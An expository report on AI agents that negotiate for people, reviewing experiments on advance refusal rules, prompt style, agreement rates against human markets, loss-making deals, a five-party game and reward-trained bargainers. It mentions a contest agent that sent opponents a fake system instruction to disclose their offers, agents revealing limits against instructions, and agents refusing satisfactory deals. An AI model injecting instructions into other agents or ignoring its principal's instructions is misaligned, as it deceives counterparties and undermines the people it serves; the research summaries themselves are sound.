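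In the one-off games, fairness explains the results better than a desire for better terms. When de Melo and colleagues had 197 people make the offers, those who programmed an agent offered an average of 7.2 tickets out of 20, compared with 6.4 for those who acted directly. People who only wanted more for themselves would have offered less. A desire for better terms also can't explain refusals in the impunity game, where refusing ends the game and leaves the proposer's share untouched.

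A negotiation with several rounds is harder to interpret. In the last of the 2018 experiments, 96 people played the seller of a consignment of mobile phones and bargained over price, warranty and the length of a financing contract. The best deal was worth 760 points to the seller, and failing to reach a deal was worth zero. The buyer, again a script, made very small concessions, and its sixth and final offer was worth 140 points. Sellers who bargained directly reached a deal 44% of the time, compared with 23% for sellers who had trained an agent with example decisions. The last demand averaged 307 points for the direct sellers and 484 for the agents.

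Since all of the buyer's offers were bad, a fair seller and a greedy seller would have behaved alike. The sellers also didn't know what a deal was worth to the buyer, so they couldn't have worked out an equal split. Every seller who failed to agree would have done better by accepting even the first offer, which was worth 30 points. But they didn't know how many rounds there would be, so holding out for more may have been a reasonable strategy.

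### Which answer should count

Suppose the bicycle seller tells his agent to refuse anything below $65. A buyer offers $62, which is more than the $60 the seller could get from the repair shop. The agent refuses and the buyer leaves. Whether the refusal was a mistake depends on whether we give more weight to what the seller decided in advance or to what he would have decided when offered $62.

There is a good case for the seller's advance decision, because he made it calmly, after considering a range of offers, and with no buyer in front of him holding cash. People often explain refusals in the ultimatum game by anger at the proposer. If anger were the main cause, deciding beforehand should make people more willing to accept. In these experiments it made them less willing, which suggests that they refused on principle. De Melo and colleagues favour this reading and recommend that designers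 let users customise their agents. They also expect agents that refuse unfair offers to improve social welfare in the long run, because fewer offers will end in rejection. That could happen if proposers learn that low offers fail, but a person who sells one bicycle has almost no influence on what buyers offer later, so he just loses $2.

The case for deciding later is that an advance rule can miss what the person wants when it matters. Refusing an offer on a form costs little because most of the listed offers are hypothetical, but refusing an actual offer costs real money. In a real sale, the seller may also have learned something since he wrote the rule, such as that nobody else has called all week or that the buyer is a student he would like to help. In the experiments, the people who answered directly learned only which offer had arrived, and many still chose differently.

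The experiments can't show which answer is better, because they compared different people and didn't measure whether those who programmed a refusal later regretted it. A more informative test would show people the offer their agent was about to refuse, let them overrule the agent, and ask them a week later which decision they preferred. If most people overruled the agent and were still glad a week later, the rule they gave it in advance would be a poor statement of their wishes.

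A rule that expresses fairness also works less well in a market than in the laboratory. Everyone in the ultimatum game knows there are 20 tickets, but the bicycle seller's agent sees only the buyer's offer of $62, not her limit. If she would pay up to $80, the seller gets a tenth of the surplus. If her limit is $64, then $62 is an even split, and a minimum of $65 rules out a deal he would consider fair. To follow his principle, the agent would have to estimate her limit, and an overestimate would make it refuse fair offers.

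Recent experience also affects what people authorise. Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), asked people to imagine they had bought a negotiating agent and to rate 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Participants then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with a software opponent and rated the tactics again. Some opponents first demanded nearly everything and gave way slowly, while others made fair offers throughout. The analysis covered 225 people who passed the researchers' checks.

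| Tactic | Opponent | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Tough | 3.63 | 4.09 |
| Misrepresentation | Fair | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Negative emotion, such as anger | Tough | 3.59 | 3.99 |
| Negative emotion, such as anger | Fair | 3.93 | 3.50 |

People's ratings of negotiating tactics rose after they faced a tough opponent, even though these opponents never lied and half were pleasant throughout. Whether the opponent was pleasant or rude had no significant effect on the ratings, and the rise remained when Mell and colleagues controlled for the score. However, people who faced a tough opponent happened to start with lower ratings, so part of the rise may be regression to the mean. Because the ratings concerned tactics, they don't show that people would set a higher minimum price. They do suggest that someone who writes instructions after a hard negotiation may authorise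 lies they would have ruled out beforehand, and the agent may then tell those lies to buyers who bargain fairly.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Participants in the ultimatum experiments could give an answer for each of 21 possible offers. A car buyer can't answer every possible offer in advance, because the price, the car's condition, the delivery date and the warranty may all vary. People who use LLM agents therefore write instructions in ordinary language and leave the model to handle whatever the instructions don't cover.

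In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra studied what happens when different people write these instructions. Participants wrote prompts for agents that bought and sold cars, and the researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. As Liang and Xu point out, the researchers kept the model the same and varied only the people. Even with one model writing everyone's messages, outcomes were, according to Imas, if anything more spread out than when people bargained themselves.

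Imas and colleagues found that the gender and personality of the people who wrote the agents' prompts helped to explain the results, even though the agents had no information about the writers. Some of these effects were the opposite of those seen in ordinary bargaining between people. They also found that people differ considerably in "machine fluency", their term for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own aims.

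Notes on a talk about the study suggest that fluency involves writing prompts with a rich set of instructions. Bad prompts only set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price. Besides her $80 limit, the bicycle buyer could tell her agent that she needs the bicycle by Friday, has found no other, and would rather pay $5 more than haggle for another day.

The notes compare a prompt to the contract an employer gives a human agent. A contract can't cover every situation, and the model's training influences what the agent does where a prompt has gaps. The agent's owner can't inspect that influence but can learn about it by experiment. For example, a bicycle buyer could run her agent against a few practice sellers and see whether it refuses an offer she would accept.

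Results can vary because people want different things from a deal, as well as because they differ in skill. If a buyer pays more because she told her agent to be quick and friendly, the agent has served her well. Another buyer could pay the same price because she forgot to mention a rival offer, and be poorly served. Imas and colleagues describe this kind of delegation as open to "specification hazard", and the second buyer's omission is a simple case of a specification going wrong.

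### Warm and dominant prompts

The most evidence on how prompts affect agents comes from the competition in which other agents kept walking away from a ruthless one. Liang and Xu report a final count of 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the results in detail, using earlier totals of 180,098 negotiations and 278 prompt writers.

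Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to act as if it knew nothing about negotiation beyond what was in the entrant's prompt. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. GPT-4.5 scored the prompts from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both.

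Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and gained more overall, though Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the two contract exercises, so their overall advantage came from closing more deals. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal but more often ended without one, which is the acceptance dilemma again.

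Comparing only completed deals makes tough agents look better than they are. Friendly agents close more deals, and the extra ones probably include several where there was little to gain. Those deals lower the friendly agents' average, even though each one makes a principal better off.

The transcripts help explain the difference in deal rates. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more often and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching agreement. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended in deadlock. An entry called Therapist 2.0 combined both styles and was good at both closing deals and claiming value. Its instructions, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), put building rapport above everything else but also told the agent to use what it learned "to get every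 drop of value you can".

Some prompts worked for reasons unrelated to tone. The overall winner, NegoMate, had to analyse its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before each negotiation. Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to best and final, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. It claimed a lot of value but left one of the worst impressions in the contest.

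These findings are correlations, because entrants chose their own prompts. People who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and telling it to forget everything about negotiation probably made the entrants' prompts more influential. In Anthropic's Project Deal, by contrast, telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

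The value of a warm prompt also depends on each side's alternatives to a deal. An agent that failed to buy or sell the chair scored zero, and one that failed to agree on a contract scored 500 points out of a possible 3,500, so agents often lost a lot by not reaching a deal. A seller with another buyer waiting loses less when talks fail. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

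### What a short interview leaves out

The contest's organisers told every agent what its alternative was and how to value a deal. In ordinary use, the principal has to supply this information, and few people will write several pages of instructions for a small deal, such as one over a second-hand bicycle. A short interview is easier, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* began with one, in which Claude asked employees which belongings they might sell and what they might like to buy. The agents then bargained over items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

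An interview of this kind can reveal what someone wants to sell and the lowest price they would take, but it is much less likely to reveal how they would trade one term against another. The phone negotiation had three issues with nine levels each, which makes 729 possible contracts. Sellers taught their agents with 21 example decisions, and de Melo and colleagues told them that machine learning would work out the rest. That was a fairly easy case, because a table gave the sellers the exact number of points for every term. Someone selling their own phone has no such table, and may not know whether a longer warranty is worth $10 or $30 to them until a buyer asks for one.

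Even a simple answer can be ambiguous. A seller who gives $65 as the lowest price may prefer keeping the bicycle to accepting less, or may feel that $62 would be unfair. The seller may also be exaggerating to make the agent bargain harder, as users of the early MIT marketplace did. The agent should respond differently to a $62 offer in each case, but it receives the same number in all three.

It is also easy to overlook a person's circumstances. A prompt can make an agent more or less patient, but only if someone has thought to ask about the deadline. Answers also go out of date. If the repair shop stops buying bicycles on Tuesday, the minimum price the seller set on Monday is too high, and the agent will keep enforcing it until the seller remembers to change it.

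Asking about concrete offers would probably reveal more than asking about limits. An interviewer could ask the seller whether he would take $62 from a buyer who will collect the bicycle tonight, and then whether he would still take it if he knew she would have paid $80. If he says yes and then no, he objects to the unequal split, and a minimum price of $65 would misrepresent that objection. Asking again about $62 after two weeks without a sale would show how much waiting matters to him. If he answers that it depends, the agent should bring that offer back to him before refusing it.

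Better questions can't remove the difficulty entirely, because people may not have a settled answer to report. If the experiments on advance decisions carry over to real sales, a seller who works through a list of low offers will set a higher minimum than he would apply with a buyer at the door. Blount and Bazerman's result suggests that presenting those offers one by one could raise the minimum further. The designer who chooses the interview format therefore affects how often the agent refuses, even if the seller believes he set the limit himself.

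## How often current agents refuse good deals and accept bad ones

In most tests so far, LLM agents have reached agreement more often than people do in real markets, and they have lost more through poor terms than through failed deals. There are some large exceptions in both directions. There were reasons to expect delegated bargaining to break down more often than ordinary haggling. People who instruct an agent in advance tend to rule out low offers that they would accept in person, and agents might also hold out longer than people do, since software doesn't get tired or embarrassed.

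### How often people fail to agree

On eBay's Best Offer platform, a buyer can offer less than the listed price, and the seller can accept, decline or make a counter-offer. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3.3 million of these negotiations from eight weeks of 2016 on eBay's German site. Asking prices averaged about $100, and 44% of the negotiations ended in a sale.

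Halfway through the eight weeks, eBay began letting website users, but not mobile app users, attach a short message to an offer. Among bargainers who used messages, negotiations broke down 14% less often, a drop of eight percentage points. The effect grew over four weeks, apparently because regular sellers learned what to write. LLM agents, which write messages at almost no cost, may have an advantage over people who only type in a price.

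The other 56% of negotiations include many justified refusals, because some buyers valued the item less than the seller did. To find out how many worthwhile deals failed, Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 12,012 negotiations over 36 products on eBay's American site in 2012 and 2013. Buyers and sellers on eBay don't reveal their limits, but their choices narrow them down. A buyer who offers $70 for a phone values it at $70 or more, and a seller who accepts $75 values it at $75 or less. By also assuming, for example, that buyers who make higher opening offers tend to value the item more, Freyberger and Larsen could calculate the minimum share of negotiations in which a worthwhile deal was possible.

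For one popular mobile phone, a worthwhile deal was possible in 50.8% of negotiations, but only 27.6% ended in a sale, so at least 46% of the worthwhile deals failed. This lower bound was 37% for the median product and ranged from 18% to 54% across products. It was smaller when sellers used a very simple bargaining agent, an eBay option that automatically accepted offers above a secret price or declined offers below one. However, the sellers who chose this option may have differed from the rest in other ways.

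Professionals lose a smaller share of worthwhile deals than eBay users do. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) analyzes about 265,000 negotiations in the American wholesale used-car market, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks. About 35% of the negotiations failed. In 17% to 24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, but they didn't trade. Measured the same way as the eBay figures, roughly 21% to 27% of the worthwhile deals failed, and the market lost 12% to 23% of the available gains.

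Private information explains little of this loss. Larsen estimated that the best possible rules for people who can't see each other's limits would lose $9 to $59 a car, while actual bargaining lost $223 to $1,123 more than that. Better bargaining could in principle recover most of the loss, though the best rules may be too complicated for anyone to use.

### How often agents fail to agree

Bergemann and colleagues ran their tournament with five models from the first half of 2025: o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3-0324. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon. Only 400 of the items allowed a worthwhile deal, so one was possible in 10,000 negotiations and impossible in the other 5,000. The agents reached a deal in about 94% of the 10,000.

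Two other studies found even fewer failures. In the main experiment by Liang and Xu, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of 2,160 negotiations, all of which had gains from trade. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, in which each model faces the same simulated counterpart in 1,200 negotiations with gains from trade and 600 without. Twelve of the models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were current in spring 2026, and they closed between 95.1% and 99.9% of the worthwhile deals. The thirteenth, the older GPT-4o-mini, closed 52.2%.

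| Who bargained | Worthwhile deals that failed |
|---|---|
| People on eBay's American site, median product | at least 37% |
| Firms in the wholesale used-car market | about 21–27% |
| Five LLMs from 2025, in the tournament | about 6% |
| Nine LLMs from 2024 and 2025, over supply contracts | 1.1% |
| Twelve LLMs from 2026, on TERMS-Bench | 0.1–4.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, on TERMS-Bench | 48% |

The agents had an easier task than the people. In the tournament, for a Craigslist item posted at $100, the seller's limit fell between $30 and $45 and the buyer's between $20 and $105. When a worthwhile deal existed, the gap between the limits averaged about $34, which left a lot of room for error. Unlike the agents, an eBay buyer can lose interest or buy from another seller, and at the time of the American study each side could make only three offers. The counterpart in TERMS-Bench never walks away from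 an offer it could accept, so holding out is less risky there than with a person.

People also agree more often in the laboratory than on eBay. Liang and Xu cite a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman in which people bargaining with private information had high agreement rates and little delay. The table therefore can't show that an LLM would close more deals than a person in the same position. But it is evidence against the idea that LLM agents usually lose worthwhile deals by refusing to compromise.

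### Why the toughest opener closed the most deals

In the tournament, o3 took the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals in both roles.

| Model | Worthwhile deals closed as buyer | Share of surplus as buyer | Worthwhile deals closed as seller | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
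| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | about 94% | 35.1% | about 92% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 57.6% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them, closing an average of 55% of the remaining gap to its limit each round. A bicycle seller with a limit of $60 who bargained like this would ask for $182, then $115, $85 and $71. The opening price is more than twice what a buyer with a limit of $80 can pay, but that buyer can accept the fourth offer. A high opening price loses a deal only if the seller stays there or the price drives the buyer away, and these buyers were LLMs with no other seller to turn to.

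Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, charging each buyer according to what they will pay. A seller who starts high and comes down in steps sells to an eager buyer early at a high price and to a stubborn one later at a lower price. As a seller, o3 kept 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini-2.5-Flash and 67.7% against itself.

Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up 67% of the remaining distance to its limit per round and bargained for the fewest rounds, yet it closed the fewest deals. This is probably because a buyer who makes large concessions nears its limit before the seller has come down enough. Suppose the bicycle buyer opens at $50 and concedes at that rate, so her next offers are $70 and $77. The seller described above is then asking for $85. She can raise her offer by only $3 more, and a deal seems out of reach. If her agent quits then,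 it misses the seller's next offer of $71. Bergemann and colleagues did find that Gemini-2.5-Flash walked away more often as a buyer, but they didn't test this explanation.

Gemini-2.5-Flash also failed more often when buying for people with low limits, who usually have less room for a deal. It closed 80% of worthwhile deals in the second-lowest fifth of buyers' limits and 90% in the highest, whereas o3 closed at least 97% throughout. As a seller, Gemini-2.5-Flash did about as well as GPT-4.1, so its accommodating manner hurt its results only when it was buying.

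Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded most slowly as a seller and lost some deals as a result, closing 91.7%, the lowest rate in that role. Holding out was still worthwhile on average, because Gemini kept 66.6% of the available surplus even with failed deals counted as zero, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4.1, which closed more deals.

These patterns are only suggestive, because they come from just five models, all of which were advised to open aggressively. They fit the results for warm and dominant prompts in the earlier competition better than they first appear to. The dominant agents there deadlocked after long conversations, whereas o3 started far from the other side's position and then moved closer.

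### Slow deals and poor terms

Liang and Xu gave their agents a harder task than agreeing on a price. A seller and a buyer negotiate both the number of units in an order and the total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40. The best order matches expected sales, creating a surplus of about $2,160 at the higher level or $960 at the lower. Both sides get nothing if they fail to agree within ten rounds.

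The study tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The strongest were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, all from late 2025. The middle tier was GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-32B, also from 2025. The older baseline tier was GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, from 2024, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 2025. The study ran 9,840 negotiations in all. The figures that follow come from the main 2,160, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

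| Tier | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | The same, after discounting for delay | Someone accepted a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Overall, the agents achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. Of the missing 4.6 points, 2.9 came from orders of the wrong size, 1.1 from failed negotiations and 0.6 from deals that lost money for someone. The agents thus lost less surplus by refusing too much than by agreeing to poor contracts.

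But the agents refused often enough to prolong the bargaining. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. In theory, a seller who moves first should make an offer that suits a buyer with high demand. That buyer accepts at once, and a buyer with low demand replies with a smaller order, which the seller accepts. The LLM sellers instead opened with about 60 units, halfway between 40 and 80, which suits neither buyer, and more rounds of offers followed.

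How much delay matters depends on how quickly a deal loses value. Liang and Xu told each agent how much its gains would shrink with every round. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of $100 is worth $90 in round two and $81 in round three. The agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on how impatient the two sides were. The real loss may be close to nothing, because LLMs can exchange several rounds in under a minute, but it could be large if a manager has to approve every offer. The choice of model therefore depends on how much is lost by waiting. Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% of the surplus before discounting, but it took 3.75 rounds, and after discounting it achieved only 50.8%, the worst result of the nine models.

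On TERMS-Bench too, models that closed nearly every deal got very different prices. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the worthwhile deals and captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. For the bicycle with a $20 surplus, the difference is about $3.40 per negotiation. Zhang and colleagues also found that all 13 models captured less when the counterpart's messages honestly reflected its stance than when the messages revealed little. This information should have helped the agents, but warm messages led them to concede too much.

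The division of the surplus in the supply contracts also depended on which company had made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max buyers got 91%, but this doesn't show that the model is an unusually tough buyer, because the seller was also Qwen3-Max.

Another 1,440 negotiations paired the strongest models from different companies, which separated each model's results as a buyer from its results as a seller. Qwen3-Max got about 60% as a buyer, less than Gemini-3-Pro's 67%, and kept only 27% as a seller. It had done so well as a buyer against itself mainly because it sells cheaply. Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and GPT-5.2 kept 43%. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement, so deal rates alone would have shown no difference between the three models.

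### Accepting a loss

In 5,000 of the tournament negotiations, there were no gains from trade, so any agreement would lose money for at least one side. These negotiations directly tested whether agents accept bad deals, and the agents ended about 99% of them without a deal.

The remaining 1% was concentrated in a few pairings. In its 1,000 negotiations as a seller with no gains from trade, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 23 times (2.3%), always to o3, one of five buyers it faced. Gemini-2.5-Flash made 19 such sales, also all to o3. The two models sold at a loss in 11.5% and 9.5% of their negotiations with o3, respectively. As a seller, o3 never sold at a loss.

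Instructing an agent to calculate its own gain before committing protected it against ordinary opponents but not always against a persistent one. Someone who tests their agent only against easy opponents could wrongly conclude that it never sells at a loss. In real negotiations, the other side chooses its own agent and may choose a persistent one.

Arithmetic errors caused most of the losses in the supply contracts. Liang and Xu had told the agents to reject any contract with a negative profit, but 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in a losing contract. Buyers usually erred by overestimating revenue. Suppose a buyer who expects to sell about 40 units at $60 each agrees to take 50 for $2,400. The buyer will sell only about 39 units on average, for $2,350, and so will lose $50 on average, even though paying $48 a unit seems to leave a healthy margin. Sellers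 made fewer mistakes, probably because they only had to check that the payment covered a known cost.

Both of these models answer without first working through the problem step by step, unlike the other seven, which are reasoning models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only reasoning model in the baseline tier, had a rate of 2.9%. Since the two non-reasoning models were also the oldest, the study can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

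Newer models did much better at bargaining over simple prices. In TERMS-Bench, the 13 models together made only one losing agreement in 7,800 negotiations where no deal could benefit both sides, even though some simulated counterparts used pressure. A few models broke the rules in up to 2% of negotiations, for instance by offering a price beyond their own limit. Such an offer can cause a loss if the other side accepts it.

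### Five parties and a saboteur

Agreement rates vary far more when several parties must agree. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects with five issues, such as budget and location. In each of up to 15 rounds, one agent proposed a complete deal and the others voted. A deal needed the support of four of the five agents. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail, so all four others usually had to agree. Two of those four had instructions to bargain hard. Every game contained a deal that was good enough for all four.

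Many agreements left a party with less than its minimum. The last column of the table leaves these out.

| Model | Games ending in agreement | Games ending in agreement with no party below its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 94% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 36% |
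| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 47% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 41.5% |

The models date from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had the highest agreement rate but the fewest sound agreements. With reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast never accepted less than their minimum, but they failed to agree in more than half of the games. DeepSeek-V4-Flash largely avoided both accepting bad deals and refusing good ones, so avoiding one error doesn't require making the other.

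Holding out for better terms explains much of the failure. Hard bargainers running on Gemini-2.5-Flash rejected 72% of the proposals that met their own minimum, and those running on Grok-4.1-Fast rejected 81%. One of them reasoned that round 8 of 15 was "way too early to settle". Holding out could work for one agent facing one counterpart, but here two agents did it at once and the saboteur almost never voted for a deal. If two agents each independently accept a satisfactory deal one time in four, both accept it only one time in sixteen. In the experiment, about one in ten of the honest agents' proposals that would have suited all four passed. Some deals also failed because agents expected the saboteur to block them and so voted against them.

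Sarker and colleagues tried to reduce these failures by having each agent score how much it trusted the others and carry those scores into the next game. The agents usually identified the saboteur within five games, but this didn't reliably produce more agreements until the prompt also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting. With that guidance, Grok-4.1-Fast's agreement rate rose from 45.5% to 68.5% in a version with one hard bargainer instead of two. Random scores with the same guidance brought no significant improvement, so the agents needed real information about each other. Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok, but its agreement rate rose less.

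### People and LLMs in the same games

The fairest way to test whether agents are tougher than people is to give both the same task. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 216 people and two LLMs, the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all, and the other two could accept or refuse each one.

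In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The LLMs proposed trades that were generous to the other side, and other LLMs usually accepted them, while people proposed trades that looked fairer but that other people refused more often. A program written for the game did best, with up to 80% of the possible gain. It estimated the other players' values from what they had accepted and refused, then proposed trades that strongly favoured itself. The others often refused, but a refusal used up only one turn out of nine.

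People and LLMs never bargained with each other in the experiment, so it can't show whether people would have accepted the LLMs' generous proposals or how well the LLMs would have done against people. It does show that the LLMs bargained less hard than people when left to choose their own style.

Agents selling a house accepted lower prices than people did in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared existing data on pairs of people with four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, each bargaining with itself. The seller's lowest acceptable price was $225,000 and the buyer's highest was $235,000. The median price among people was $230,000, which split the gain evenly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain, and the other two models settled at $226,300 and $228,500. Several seller agents revealed their limit early,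 against instructions.

Bargaining position also had little effect on the models' prices. Shah and colleagues varied the time pressure and the quality of each side's alternatives across six scenarios. When GPT-4o-mini had information about the house and its neighbourhood, its median price was $225,000 in all six, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. A person selling a house with other interested buyers would surely ask for more.

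Liang and Xu cite two further comparisons, both from 2026. Kirshner and colleagues found that LLM agents were more inclined than people to agree, which raised the total gains but may have made the split less equal. Chen and Huang had people bargain as retailers against LLM suppliers. The results resembled bargaining between people in many ways, but the LLMs behaved consistently only when told a minimum profit. Zhu and colleagues warn of erratic behaviour and financial losses in consumer settings.

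### Which way an agent errs

The direct comparisons give little support to the claim that LLM agents naturally bargain harder than people, but the models in them are old, and most are small. o3 bargained hard in the tournament, but its prompt included advice to do so. It also closed more deals than the models that bargained less hard.

The same model can refuse good deals in one task and accept bad ones in another. GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of the worthwhile deals on TERMS-Bench and never accepted a loss there, yet it was involved in a losing supply contract in more than a third of its negotiations. Bad offers were easier to recognise on TERMS-Bench, where the agent had its limit as a single number and could compare any price with it. The difficult part was finding a price that the other side would take, and GPT-4o-mini gained little even when Zhang and colleagues gave it the counterpart's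 true limit. In the supply contracts, the agent had to calculate whether an offer was acceptable, and it often got this wrong. Weak agents are therefore likely to refuse too much when they have a clear limit and to accept too much when they have to work it out themselves.

When two parties bargain over a price, stronger models refuse good deals and accept bad ones less often. They are most likely to refuse good deals when their principals tell them to hold out and several others must also agree, and most likely to accept bad ones when a better negotiator presses them. Principals are partly responsible for the refusals, but a seller who tells an agent to bargain hard over a bicycle probably doesn't expect it to turn down four out of five satisfactory offers, as the Grok agents did.

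The tournament and TERMS-Bench do not account for how urgently the principal needs a deal, so their low failure rates probably also leave out some cases where an agent mistakenly refused an offer but later reached a deal. The discounted figures for the supply contracts come closest to capturing these mistakes, and on those figures the strongest models did no better than the weakest.

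## What training for profit does to an agent's bargaining

Most agents in the tests described so far ran on general-purpose models that nobody had trained to bargain. Developers who want a tougher agent can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to the highest rewards.

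If an agent's reward is its principal's gain, it learns to refuse a deal whenever refusing raises that gain on average, however much the other side loses. Suppose the bicycle buyer, whose limit is $80, can buy the bicycle for $72 now or refuse, with a 60% chance of then buying it for $65 and a 40% chance of no sale. Accepting gains her $8, while refusing gains her $9 on average, so an agent trained on her gains will refuse. The seller, whose limit is $60, would gain $12 from the sale at $72 but only $3 on average after a refusal, so he loses $9 on average for the buyer to gain an extra $1.

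### Practising on eBay's records

Green and Plunkett trained agents of this sort before LLMs dominated the field. *The Science of the Deal* (2022) presents their results for eBay's Best Offer listings, and their *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2023) explains the method and its difficulties.

Green and Plunkett wanted their agents to practise against people, rather than learn by playing against themselves as a chess program can. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent holds up against anyone. In bargaining, both sides lose if they fail to agree, and a strategy that works well against one opponent may fail against another. Practising against people was impractical because the agents needed millions of negotiations, and the researchers couldn't list that many items on eBay.

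Instead, they built a simulator by training a neural network on a huge set of eBay records to predict when buyers would arrive, what they would offer and how sellers would respond. The agents then bargained with millions of these simulated people in a couple of days.

As a buyer, the agent opened lower than human buyers do and bargained for longer. As a seller, it refused most first offers, especially the generous ones. If a buyer opens at $76 for a bicycle listed at $80, the agent refuses, though many sellers would gladly accept. It does so because someone who opens at $76 can probably pay $80, and a refusal suggests that the price is firm. Human buyers often then pay the full price.

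Compared with people, the buyer agent bought more items at lower prices, and the seller agent sold more items at higher prices. Simple rules copied from the agents achieved most of these gains, so a person could use the rules too.

The main uncertainty is how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. For instance, nobody on eBay offers $0, so the records can't show how a seller would react, and Green and Plunkett had to restrict their agents to common offers. The records also show whether an offer came with a message but not its text, so these agents learned to bargain with prices alone.

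### A reward for the buyer's share

LLM agents can also practise bargaining in words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training. They bargained over 802 products from Amazon, and the buyer could send at most six messages per negotiation. The software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit if the seller mistakenly agreed to such a price.

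For a completed deal, the reward was

reward = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. A negotiation without a deal scored 0. A buyer that offered more than its budget, or broke the required format, scored −1 and the negotiation ended.

For the bicycle, B is $80 and C is $60. A price of $72 scores 8/20 = 0.4, a price of $65 scores 0.75, and a price of $60, which leaves the seller no profit, scores the maximum of 1. Paying the full $80 scores 0, the same as no deal. If the buyer's budget were $50, any price the seller could accept would score −1, so her best option would be to walk away and score 0.

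Dividing the buyer's gain by the gap between the limits gives the buyer's share of the surplus. A gain of $8 out of $20 therefore counts as much as a gain of $800 out of $2,000, although a principal would surely want more care taken over the second. The formula also requires the trainer to know the seller's cost. In a simulation the trainer sets that cost, but a company training an agent on its real negotiations would rarely know it.

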